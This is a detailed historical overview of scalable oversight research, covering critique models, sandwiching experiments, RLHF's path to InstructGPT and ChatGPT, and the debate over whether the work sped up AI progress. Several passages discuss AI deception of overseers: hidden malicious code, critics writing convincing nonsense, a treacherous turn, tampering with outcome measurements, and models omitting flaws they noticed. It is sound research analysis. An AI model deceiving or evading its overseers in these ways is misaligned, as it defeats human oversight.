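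On the other hand, the method gives critiques one advantage. Because a person checks each critique, the model can raise a complaint it has little confidence in and benefit if the complaint turns out to be right. This may be why critiques did better than discrimination on two artificial tasks with known answers, adding six-digit numbers and answering reading-comprehension questions. On summaries, discrimination did better even though critiques had this advantage. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer narrowed the gap but apparently did not close it.

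#### What the gap means for training

Training a policy on ratings informed by critiques does not discourage flaws that neither the rater nor the critic can point out. Leike told Filan that, for this reason, a large gap between the flaws a model can detect and those it can point out would be very worrying. A small gap would be somewhat reassuring, even about deliberate sabotage. If one copy of a model hid malicious code in a program, another copy should be able to detect it and, with a small gap, would probably report it. This reasoning depends on whether training a discriminator can draw out whatever the model has learned about flaws. Leike thinks it can, given enough data, because this training can adjust every part of the model.

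The researchers also used the planted flaws to test a simple form of debate, in which one model answers, another criticizes, and the judge accepts the answer only if the critique fails. The model had to choose between an honest answer and a misleading one, either directly, by estimating whether each had a flaw, or indirectly, by writing many critiques of each and treating the highest helpfulness score as a sign of a flaw. Writing more critiques improved the indirect method, but its performance leveled off below that of the direct method. Saunders and colleagues infer that, on this task, simple debate would probably give a worse training signal than ordinary human feedback. They suspect that the helpfulness score favored small but undeniable complaints over serious ones.

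*Mind the Gap* (2024) examined a related gap, the difference between models' ability to generate answers and their ability to discriminate between good and bad ones. It reports that the smallest models could not improve their answers by checking them. With some methods of checking, the relative benefit grew with the amount of computing used to train the model. These results do not show that models explain the flaws they detect.

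*MMPCBench* (2026) examines explanation more directly by giving models flawed inputs and comparing the errors they note in their reasoning with those they mention in their replies. Across five models, the replies omitted 46% of the problems noted in the reasoning. The models caught similar numbers of errors while reasoning but differed much more in how many they reported. Because these models had already put the flaws into words, this failure should be easier to correct than the one OpenAI suspected in 2022.

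### A task that raters could already do

The main limitation Saunders and colleagues acknowledge is that their task "is not actually very hard for humans to evaluate". A rater needs only about ten minutes to judge an answer, so assistance can't save much time. The researchers warn that the benefits of assistance might not carry over to harder tasks, where it would be most valuable.

The critic's output was also unlikely to include anything raters could not have worked out themselves. The critic was trained to imitate critiques from the same group of raters, so in effect it passed on the more careful work of some raters to others. Because it was not trained with reinforcement learning, the researchers did not expect it to write critiques that no rater would have written. The experiment shows that a model can make people more thorough, but not that it can provide knowledge they lack.

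Reinforcement learning might produce a stronger critic, but it would bring back the problem critiques were meant to solve. If raters reward critiques that sound convincing, the critic may learn to write convincing nonsense, which would distort the raters' judgments of the answers. Filan put this objection to Leike, who called it one of the key open questions. Leike suggested deliberately training a model to be deceptive and measuring how hard it would be to get that model past the raters and their assistants.

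The raters' judgments were an uncertain standard even on an easy task. Raters agreed with one another about 75% of the time when comparing answers or critiques, and some of the flaws they recorded with AI help were trivial. One assisted rater identified a planted flaw, marked it as critical and still gave the answer 7 out of 7.

The idea itself also has limits. Some flaws may be impossible to put into words. On subjective questions, every answer may be open to some valid criticism, because people want different things. And checking a critique is not always easier than judging the answer. For example, a critique of a climate change plan may raise a difficult economic question, which may depend on predictions about the climate.

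According to the Alignment Forum post, the work was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI in a realistic setting, but was "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach would work for alignment in practice. Saunders and colleagues proposed moving to harder tasks with clearer answers, including mathematics, cryptic crosswords, questions about whole books, and code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained critics for code with RLHF.

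## 2021–2022: Raters short of time versus raters short of knowledge

Raters could have judged the book summaries properly by reading the books, and raters in the critique study needed only about ten minutes to judge an answer. These raters faced an effort gap, meaning they were short of time or patience. Raters with a competence gap lack the knowledge or skill to judge the work well, even with ample time. Neither term is standard, but researchers often mention both problems, as when Saunders and colleagues wrote that checking code or factual claims takes "a lot of effort and expertise". People who supervise AI that knows or reasons better than they do will often lack the expertise, and the experiments on books and critiques did not test ways to make up for that.

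### Would more hours close the gap?

One way to tell whether raters lack time or knowledge is to ask whether more hours would solve their problem. For book summaries, more hours mostly would, since raters who had read a novel usually agreed about which model summaries were better. Some of the remaining disagreement was probably about what matters in a book, which more reading would not settle.

The critique study is a less clear case. Its raters had no time limit, yet without help they found only 27% of the planted flaws. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the study as evidence of a fundamental problem, that people judge difficult work badly "even given perfect information and extended time". It separately lists mistakes due to limited time, attention or care as a tractable problem. But the raters seem not to have used the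 extra time, since in an earlier trial they spent only about six minutes on each answer. They also had the knowledge they needed, since raters from the same group had invented the flaws. This still looks like an effort gap, though closing it might take better incentives, not just more time.

The result was different for specialist questions. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. The freelancers saw an AI model's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They answered 74% of the questions correctly, or 73% if the model also suggested what to look up. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing the model's answers also averaged 73%.

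The research was of some use, because people in a related experiment who had no help were right only 55% of the time on questions from the same fields. But it did not enable the freelancers to identify the model's mistakes, and it left them more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Some freelancers were allowed to spend more than 20 minutes, but few did, so the study cannot show what a whole day would have achieved.

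Whether raters are short of time or short of knowledge is therefore a matter of degree. The freelancers could have trained as surgeons given enough years, so the useful question is whether the hours someone could reasonably spend on one judgment would be enough. The answer also depends on the person. Two of the ten people who worked without the model answered 90% and 88% of the questions correctly, more than any of the 106 who saw its answers.

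An employer can often close an effort gap by paying for more hours of ordinary work, but a competence gap is harder to close this way. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that crowd workers can label the sentiment of a text but cannot reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes a similar argument about writing test questions for the most capable models. It argues that ten thousand less expert people would mostly produce easy and medium questions, and could not replace a hundred experts.

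Experts also have gaps in their knowledge, because they specialize more narrowly as problems get harder. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) suggests asking them only to rule out answers they know are wrong. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but certain that one of the proposed diagnoses is wrong. Researchers can use these judgments to test and train models.

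### Cotra's sandwiching proposal

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (March 2021), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, proposed a way to study competence gaps with existing models. The post appeared between the Reddit and book experiments. Her main example was medical advice. GPT-3 had been trained on far more text about illness than most people who answer health questions on Reddit had read, but by default it imitated those people instead of giving the best advice it could. Cotra asked how people who know less about medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

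She called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it had the potential to outperform a particular group of people at a particular task. She was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, which no program can score. Go did not qualify, although AI played it better than anyone, because the result of each game provides an exact training signal.

Her proposal was to "sandwich" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. Experts first train a version of the model with their own examples and feedback. Researchers then look for a way for the less capable group to train a version that is just as good. She gave three examples:

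- People who cannot program train a model to write short functions, and researchers compare the result with a model trained by software engineers.
- People who know very little economics or physics train a model to give long answers to questions in that field.
- People who are fluent in English or French, but barely know the other language, train a model to translate between the two.

These are all competence gaps. Cotra expected that closing them would take some combination of models that explain technical terms or summarize relevant papers, ways of splitting a problem among many people, simpler explanations from the model itself, and better training for raters.

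#### Why the experts must stay out

The experts may train the comparison model and grade the results, but they may not help the non-experts, even indirectly through written materials, because the task could then become trivial. For example, training GPT-3 on answers written by doctors would be the easiest way to get good medical advice from it. This might produce a useful product, but it would not help anyone supervise a model that knows more than any doctor.

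Without help from experts, the non-experts are in a position more like the one everyone will be in if AI outperforms the best experts. Cotra argued that if a method worked without the experts' knowledge, in several fields and for people with different levels of skill, there would be no particular reason for it to fail once a model became slightly better than the best people. This is an extrapolation that experiments with weaker models cannot confirm.

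Repeating the experiment can also let expert knowledge into the method. Bowman and colleagues describe a full procedure in which non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied, experts grade the result, and the researchers revise their method and start again. The researchers learn something from each grade that the non-experts could not have found out. The eventual goal is therefore a method that works on the first attempt at a new task, before any expert has checked the result.

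#### Where the Reddit experiment stood

Cotra considered Stiennon and colleagues' work on Reddit posts the nearest thing to what she wanted, but only "the easier version". Their policy wrote better summaries than the Reddit users had, but raters could still judge its summaries because they could read every post. She gave the researchers some credit for training and quality control that got better judgments from the raters than a naive setup would have. She also thought the method might work on much harder tasks if combined with task decomposition, and wanted to see someone try this systematically. Wu and colleagues published their work on summarizing books about six months later.

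Sandwiching is impossible when no expert is better than the model. Cotra suggested then giving experts and non-experts the same assistance and comparing the models each group trains. If a stock-picking model trained by ordinary people with assistance is as good as one trained by fund managers with the same assistance, the method does not depend on the users' expertise. Researchers could also wait a year and see which stocks went up. She was wary of relying on outcomes for long, because a sufficiently capable AI could tamper with the instruments that measure them.

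#### An old problem in a new form

An early objection to the proposal was that people have faced this problem for centuries without solving it. A business owner who needs a contract doesn't know the law, and her lawyer doesn't know exactly what she wants, so she usually gets a worse contract than she would if she were also a lawyer. If sandwiching were easy, the argument goes, owners and lawyers would already have worked it out.

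In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied a problem similar to the contract problem, but with websites. They describe the user's weakness as "situational rather than just competence-based", because she lacks both the expertise and the time to spell out what she wants. Their system divides the design of a website into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the user picks or ranks options, or replies that she doesn't know or doesn't care.

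With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting plans met 55% of the user's requirements, compared with 36% after an open-ended conversation. But the conversation was a weak baseline, since a plan written without consulting the user met 46%. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system beat a plan written without consultation by only 2 percentage points. In these tests, one language model played the user and another graded the plans, so the results are better evidence about the questioning method than about what real non-experts can supervise.

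### Choosing a good sandwiching project

A follow-up post set out four criteria for sandwiching projects and scored one idea against them. The idea was to have a model answer questions about a document that nearly fills its input, while each person training it sees only snippets of about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

| Criterion | What it requires | Score for the snippet idea | Main reason for the score |
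|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned metric | A trustworthy way to tell whether the method worked | 5 out of 5 | People who can read the whole document can check the answers |
| Narrowly superhuman model | A model that can do better than the people training it | 3 out of 5 | The model is better only because the people see so little |
| Headroom | Simple methods fall well short, mainly because they train the model toward the wrong goal | 2 out of 5 | Simple methods might already work well, and a larger model would probably do better anyway |
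| Natural plan of attack | A simple approach that is likely to work | 4 out of 5 | Several reasonable approaches exist |

Headroom is the least obvious of the four criteria. If a model fails only because it is not capable enough, a bigger model will solve the problem and the researchers will learn little about oversight. In the ideal project, bigger models do no better until somebody improves the feedback. The Reddit experiment met only a weaker version of this criterion, because better feedback and a larger model each improved the summaries.

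William Saunders, who later led the critique study, suggested the plan for the snippet project. One model would learn to judge whether a snippet supports an answer. A second would search the document for the snippet the first was likely to rate highest, and a third would choose the answer with the best evidence. People would need to read only snippets. But a snippet can mislead out of context. When a man in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the heroine's hand, for example, a snippet could make it look like a marriage proposal when he only wants to dance. Some evidence also looks relevant only to a reader who has already put two or three other facts together.

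According to the post, researchers can ensure that people are less capable than a model by limiting what those people see or how long they can think, or by choosing people who lack the relevant expertise. Its author expected artificial limits to make the analogy with superhuman AI "a bit strained", though still instructive. People without expertise would be a closer match, but models that knew enough might have been hard to find at the time.

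### One experiment with both kinds of gap

Bowman and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested a simplified form of sandwiching in 2022. Participants talked to the model in a chat window, without training it, and then answered multiple-choice questions themselves. Existing answer keys took the place of experts.

The experiment included both kinds of gap. For the competence gap, it used questions from MMLU, a collection based largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams. For the effort gap, it used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles of around 5,000 words. Each text normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes to read what they could and answer, while the model could read the whole text.

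The data-labeling company Surge AI supplied five participants for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The model had 52 billion parameters and had been trained with RLHF to be a helpful assistant. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, leaving out one participant in each group.

| Who answered | MMLU exam questions | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
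|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts, or for readers without the time limit | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model did best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and based its answer on the version its reward model scored highest. The combined vote gave more weight to more confident participants.

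People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model's best method on both tasks, and much higher than people alone. With 100 questions, the combined votes have standard errors of about 4 points, so the gains over the model are unlikely to be due to chance.

Without the model's help, voting raised scores on the exam questions by 9 points, probably because one person knew some law and another knew some history. It added hardly anything on the stories, since nobody had had time to read them. With the model's help, voting added 9 points on the stories but less than 3 on the exams. Each group had only four voters, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

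The experiment also departed from sandwiching by showing participants the correct answer after each question. This feedback let them learn which ways of using the model worked, and real overseers could not learn this in the same way. The feedback seems to have made little difference, since participants' accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

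#### Confident mistakes

Participants also stated how confident they were. On the exam questions, the model's help raised their average confidence from 54% to 80% and their accuracy from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On the stories, confidence rose from 38% to 75% and accuracy from 49% to 77%, so participants' confidence roughly matched their accuracy when they had the model's help.

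Calibration error, a more detailed measure, shows the same contrast. It is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The model's help doubled participants' calibration error on the exam questions, from 6 points to 12, but reduced it on the stories from 17 to 7. One would expect this if people could check the model's claims against a story but had to trust its claims about law or psychology.

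The combined votes were overconfident on both tasks. On the exams, the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. On the stories, it reached 99% on 89 questions, and 88% of those answers were right. So about 16 of the 22 wrong answers on the exams, and 11 of the 14 on the stories, were given with 99% confidence. The vote multiplied the participants' probabilities as if they had reached their views independently, although they had all consulted the same model.

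One published conversation shows how this can happen. A participant had to say which leadership style got the most work out of the subjects in a famous 1939 experiment. The participant asked the model about the experiment in general, then whether the laissez-faire style had produced the most work, and then whether the authoritarian style had, restarting the conversation before each new question so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The model's last two replies contradicted each other about which style was least productive, but neither favored authoritarian leadership, the correct answer. The participant chose democratic leadership. Cross-examination had revealed an inconsistency, but someone who did not already know the experiment could not use it to find the right answer.

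With the stories, participants could ask for a quotation and then search the text for it. That did not always work either. In another conversation, the model wrote that a night at a pleasure palace had distracted a space patrol captain and let a pirate escape. This was true, but the passage it quoted as proof was about the captain's lost love and did not mention the pirate. A participant who read the quotation could see that it did not support the claim, and could ask again or look elsewhere in the story. The participant in this conversation later chose the correct answer.

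#### The two people left out

Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each task for doing too well without the model. The participant excluded from the story task scored 89%, compared with an average of 49% for the other four. On the exam questions, the figures were 84% and 57%. Both excluded participants did better alone than the model did with its best method. The researchers could not rule out cheating, but based on their other dealings with the two, they believed one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

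The exclusion follows from the design, because sandwiching requires participants who perform worse than the model. It also makes the results look better, since the model was least likely to help these people, as the researchers acknowledge. Including them would have raised the average for people alone to about 63% on the exams and 57% on the stories. Both averages would still be below the model's best scores, but by only 3 points on the exams. The paper does not give these two participants' scores with the model's help, so readers cannot recalculate the main result with them included.

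The excluded participants also show that the size of each gap depends on the judge. Five minutes was apparently enough for the speed-reader, though a shorter limit might have restored the effort gap. The trivia expert already knew many of the exam answers, so only harder questions would have restored the competence gap.

### Supervising the model or deferring to it

A person can beat both her own unaided score and the model's without evaluating anything the model says, by answering the questions she knows and copying the model's answers to the rest. Recchia and colleagues found some evidence of this when they reanalyzed the data from the 2022 experiment. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. In a replication the difference was larger, 3.6 against 5.8. If careful questioning had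 produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to lead to more correct answers. But participants may also have asked more when a question was hard, so the pattern does not prove that they were deferring to the model. There was no such pattern on the stories.

A rough calculation shows how far deference alone could go. Suppose that people know a share k of the exam answers for certain and guess at random among four options on the rest. Their unaided score of 57.2% then implies

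k + (1 − k) × 0.25 = 0.572, so k ≈ 0.43

If they copy the model on the other 57% of questions, and it gets 57.2% of those right, their score becomes

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

or 76%, almost exactly the 75.4% that participants achieved. The same calculation for the stories gives 72%, somewhat less than the actual 76.8%. Real people are not always sure what they know, and the model may do worse on the questions they find hard, so the close match on the exams may be a coincidence. But it shows that the exam result does not require any skill at judging the model's arguments.

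This matters for oversight because deference works only as long as people know things that the model does not. Recchia and colleagues tested what happens without that advantage. They gave 192 people questions in the same specialist fields as the freelancers' study, chosen so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them. After talking to the model, people were right 71% of the time, far better than the 55% they managed alone but significantly worse than the 75% they would have got by always accepting the model's answer.

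Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions where the model was wrong. In 40 conversations that ended with a correct answer despite the model's error, people had noticed contradictions in its replies or worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions. The model's errors would have been harder to detect if its false answers had been consistent.

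### What a time limit can stand in for

The main argument for studying people who are short of time is that researchers can establish the correct answers cheaply and with confidence. Anyone can read one of the stories and check the answer in half an hour, so ordinary readers can serve as the experts. Researchers can also make the task harder as models improve, by shortening the time limit or lengthening the text. Questions that depend on specialist knowledge need specialists to write and check them. Recchia and colleagues had to hire experts in several fields for their 48 questions, and as models improve, researchers need harder questions and rarer experts.

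The objection is that raters short of time and raters short of knowledge may need different kinds of help. A rater who has not read a story can still understand it. If the model shows her the paragraph where the captain loses the pirate, she can judge whether it supports the answer. A quotation from a surgical textbook may be no use to a rater who does not know what the terms mean or which exceptions apply. A method that works by pointing raters to the right evidence could therefore succeed in every experiment with a time limit but fail when raters lack the concepts to understand that evidence.

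Explanations can sometimes supply the missing concepts. One exam question described a deed that restricted how buyers could divide up some farmland, and asked for the legal term. The participant asked the model to explain "negative covenant", "affirmative covenant" and "easement". After reading a few sentences of explanation, she chose the right answer, negative covenant. But the explanations all came from the model she was supposed to be checking, and participants were not allowed to look anything up elsewhere. If the definitions had been wrong, she would have had no source text, such as a story, to check them against.

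An effort gap is also not always easy to close by pointing to a passage. Participants found the model much less reliable on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, where it tended to invent details or make too much of weak hints. The evidence for such an answer is spread across the whole text, as it is for the slowly growing love or resentment that the book summaries left out. A judge with five minutes cannot gather that evidence, and no single quotation will settle the question. She has to rely on someone else's account of a text she has not read, so being short of time starts to resemble being short of knowledge. Later experiments on debate created that situation deliberately by forbidding judges to read the text.

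## 2020–2023: Why researchers chose summarization, and whether the work sped up commercial AI

Short summaries are easy to check, as are answers about a short story. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that when a summarizer makes up facts, its mistakes are "fairly low-risk and easy to spot". They expected more powerful systems to make mistakes that were riskier and harder to spot.

Summarization also had a long history in language research, and the quality of a summary depends on human judgment. The automatic metric ROUGE was already a poor substitute for that judgment, and it got worse as models improved. ROUGE matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from models trained to imitate human-written ones, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from models trained with RLHF.

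The task had to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts instead of news because copying the first few sentences of a news article already makes a very good summary. But the task could not be too hard for the models of the day. When OpenAI tried to apply human feedback to an older type of language model in 2017, the prototype did not look promising enough to continue. Saunders and colleagues stated this condition for the artificial tasks in their critique study, which had to be "difficult but possible for most models", and adjusted the difficulty by changing, for example, the number of digits in an addition problem.

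Researchers can adjust the difficulty of summarization by changing the length of the text. Checking a summary takes a minute for a Reddit post and 12 hours for a novel, but what makes a summary good stays much the same.

Wu and colleagues chose novels over other books because they believed that stories were the hardest to summarize, and they told raters to skip books that were not narratives. A single sentence of a novel usually describes a small event, so a model cannot do well by copying sentences, as GPT-2 had done with Reddit posts. The BookSum results partly support this. A program that picked the sentences from each book that best matched the study guide's summary scored 0.08 on BERTScore, compared with 0.18 for the large policies. On ROUGE-1, however, the program scored 46.6 and the large policies scored at most 43.2.

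Summaries are also useful. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that it wanted to find out whether human feedback could improve models' performance on useful tasks. Choosing a useful task made the research easier to justify, but it also meant that success might have commercial value.

### What the choice left out

People mostly agree about what a summary is for, even if they weigh coverage and accuracy differently. OpenAI warned that its procedure was "not a method for determining what the desired model behavior should be", and working on summaries gave it little practice at determining that. The researchers also did not have to deal with rare mistakes that do serious damage, since a bad summary of a novel does little harm.

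The largest omission was a model with a reason to deceive. Cotra considered this objection in her 2021 post on sandwiching. Critics feared a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well during training because it knows it is being trained, then pursues other goals once nobody can stop it. She agreed that her proposed projects were not designed to expose this and called that a weakness. But she thought that smaller acts of treachery would probably come first, and that researchers with practical experience would be better able to find and study them. She also doubted that any other line of research both addressed the problem directly and was as easy to expand.

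### From summaries to InstructGPT and ChatGPT

Paul Christiano described how the research reached OpenAI's products in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Geoffrey Irving, who had led the debate proposal, started a larger team in 2018 to train language models on human feedback, and it finished its first project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over. In a follow-up on Reddit posts, the team polished the method until it "seemed to be production-ready". Some members then began applying it to products, an effort Ryan Lowe came to lead. The team also started the work on books. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike replaced him.

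The product work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states that its method follows the 2019 and 2020 summarization experiments. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs, and the researchers again answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Five of the paper's 20 authors had worked on summarizing Reddit posts, books or both: Ouyang, Wu, Lowe, Leike and Christiano.

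The main change was the range of tasks. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Only 4.2% asked for a summary, while 45.6% asked the model to write something new, such as a story. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should stick to a given text, such as summarization, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

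The additional training for the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, or 1.8% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was at the time more cost-effective than training larger models.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT had become the default for developers using its language models. OpenAI called this the first use of its alignment research in a product, and cited the Reddit and book papers as part of that research. An earlier version had been available since January 2021, four months after the Reddit paper appeared. But OpenAI had trained that version only on written examples, without a reward model.

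OpenAI used RLHF again to train ChatGPT, a conversational model it released to the general public in November 2022. Christiano believed that a team under John Schulman had built it. Schulman co-wrote the InstructGPT paper but neither of the summarization papers.

### Early answers to the charge of helping industry

Cotra had considered the commercial effects before ChatGPT existed. She accepted that making models more useful overlaps with what a profit-seeking company would do. But she expected companies to work hard on results that were never much in doubt, or to build tools for one application. She wanted research into general methods that let people get more from a model than they could demonstrate or judge themselves.

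She was less worried than many of her colleagues that research like hers would attract investment in AI. AI spending was then tens of billions of dollars a year, about a hundred times what she thought might go into such research. But she conceded that exciting demonstrations attract investors more than written arguments do, which made her somewhat less enthusiastic about her own proposal.

One reader objected that most of those billions did little to advance general AI, while alignment researchers would be training the most general models available. The objection has some merit, because Cotra herself wrote that much of the commercial money went to narrow applications such as self-driving cars. If the relevant total is smaller, the effect might be larger than she assumed, but that doesn't establish how large it was.

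### A few days or several weeks

Christiano published his defense about two months after ChatGPT's release. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress in those years by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, because training on good examples worked nearly as well. He expected it to become more important, but thought others would have developed it by then anyway. He also doubted that holding back useful research would make AI safer. He thought that if people underestimated what models could do, they would invest less at first and then catch up abruptly. He compared holding back research to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay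 painful and the public resists new ones.

The strongest reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of additional investment in AI research. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

Christiano at first found the $10 billion implausible, because so many other things had also affected investment, including GPT-3 itself and decisions at Google. If each had been worth $10 billion or more, he argued, the effects would add up to far more than investment had actually varied. A later comment pointed out that independent effects do not add up in this way. A hundred independent influences, each moving investment up or down by about $10 billion, produce a typical combined swing of

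√100 × $10 billion = $100 billion

and not $1,000 billion. Habryka also explained that he was counting total investment of $200–500 billion, including internal spending at large companies. Christiano replied that he could probably accept an increase of 2–5% on that definition. They still disagreed about how much time the money would save.

| Who made the estimate | What would not have happened | How much later powerful AI would arrive |
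|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Part of the apparent gap arises because Christiano's "few days" covers one person's work, while the larger figures cover a whole product. If RLHF was responsible for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's estimate implies 4–8 weeks for the method, and the summarization experiments would account for only part of that. The two men's estimates for the release itself differed by a factor of four to eight, mainly because Habryka thought the new money would go more directly into general AI and might intensify the race. All of these figures are guesses, and neither man had a way to measure the effect.

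#### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users and made it easy to try, and because the public had not noticed how far models had advanced since GPT-3. He thought a model trained on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Participants in the discussion looked for evidence in two earlier OpenAI models. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Several people who had used both found the difference modest, and smaller than the improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. This suggests that reinforcement learning added little, but it does not show that human ratings were unimportant, because text-davinci-002 also depended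 on them. The earlier, larger improvement is also hard to interpret, because the later models were built on a better base model, GPT-3.5.

In a more controlled comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred InstructGPT to a baseline trained only on written examples about 73% of the time. This counts against the claim that imitation works nearly as well, but InstructGPT had also learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts, while the baseline had only about 13,000 prompts with written answers. A company might have narrowed the gap by having its raters spend all their time writing examples.

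Habryka also cited as evidence Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and became notorious for hostile conversations in February 2023. He argued that Microsoft had probably trained it without RLHF, and that the result was not fit to sell. Christiano replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not, which suggested that it was simply badly trained. The account of its training was an outsider's guess, so the case is weak evidence either way. One suggestion in the discussion was that RLHF does less to improve a model's typical answer than to prevent its worst ones, which may matter more to a company deciding whether to release a product.

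### Would companies have built it anyway?

Christiano was confident that somebody would have built RLHF or something equally good anyway. He thought Schulman, who specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, would have done it. Habryka answered that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system when ChatGPT appeared. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also thought that Schulman, who cared about safety, might have stayed away from the work if persuaded that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

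The research record offers some support for Christiano. Stiennon and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Florian Böhm and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, trained a reward model on human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries. They then used it to train a summarization model, and people preferred its summaries to those of a model trained on ROUGE. So others were already working on the idea, but on a much smaller scale and far from any product. Cotra guessed in 2021 that without Christiano, a human feedback paper as large and as good as the Reddit one would probably have taken another year or so.

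She cited this in favor of such research, but a year's head start can benefit companies as well as safety researchers. One critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference. He rejected this argument because the main effect of most scientific work is to make something happen sooner. His case therefore depends on his belief that his team did the work before it mattered much commercially, giving safety researchers time to start on the next problem.

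Christiano acknowledged that this head start had been less useful than he had hoped. The objection to his work that he found most compelling was that most of the research meant to build on RLHF, such as debate and task decomposition, did not work well with GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for better models and done something else in the meantime. He had expected these methods to start giving interesting results with Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

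### Was the practice worth having?

Christiano's main argument for the work was that debate and recursive reward modeling need the same components as RLHF, including a way to learn from expensive human judgments. Researchers therefore had to build RLHF, the simpler method, before they could test the other two. He also thought that few people would take an interest in the problems RLHF might leave unsolved until someone had used it.

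Some critics compared this reasoning to the case for gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Christiano accepted the comparison for some experiments, such as training a model to find out how close it is to dangerous abilities, and said researchers need to weigh the risks and benefits of those carefully. He thought most of the work he favored carried no such risk. For example, researchers could train a weak model under a weak overseer and watch whether it behaves well only until it can overpower that overseer. Summarization experiments could not have tested this, because the models had no way to act against their raters.

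Later events partly support both sides. The team that developed RLHF went on to work on task decomposition and critiques, as Christiano had intended. But RLHF reached customers within about a year and a half of the Reddit paper, whereas the 2018 proposals for scalable oversight were still mostly confined to research in 2026. *PSA*, a later forum post, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. The few exceptions it lists include the Alignment Research Center, which pursues an idea of Christiano's, and parts of Google DeepMind, where some researchers work on debate. *PSA* acknowledges that making current models behave well might help with the harder problem, and gives monitoring models' written reasoning as an example.

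### Did the method hide problems?

Critics also argued that RLHF removes the visible symptoms of bad behavior but leaves the causes in place, so developers feel safer than they should. Christiano agreed that RLHF trains models to avoid what looks bad, and that some bad behavior looks fine. He replied that researchers can still study models trained without it, or have a weak overseer train a model and a stronger overseer check the results. He also thought that without RLHF, companies would cover up the same faults with cruder methods instead of looking for deeper fixes.

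An example from Ouyang and colleagues shows what the critics had in mind. They asked both models why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The original GPT-3 answered that a person who eats socks is "tasting the essence of enlightenment", which nobody would take seriously. InstructGPT gave a measured paragraph about what "some experts believe" and noted that there was no hard scientific evidence, but did not point out that people do not eat socks. The researchers suspected that InstructGPT often hedged partly because they had instructed contractors to reward humility.

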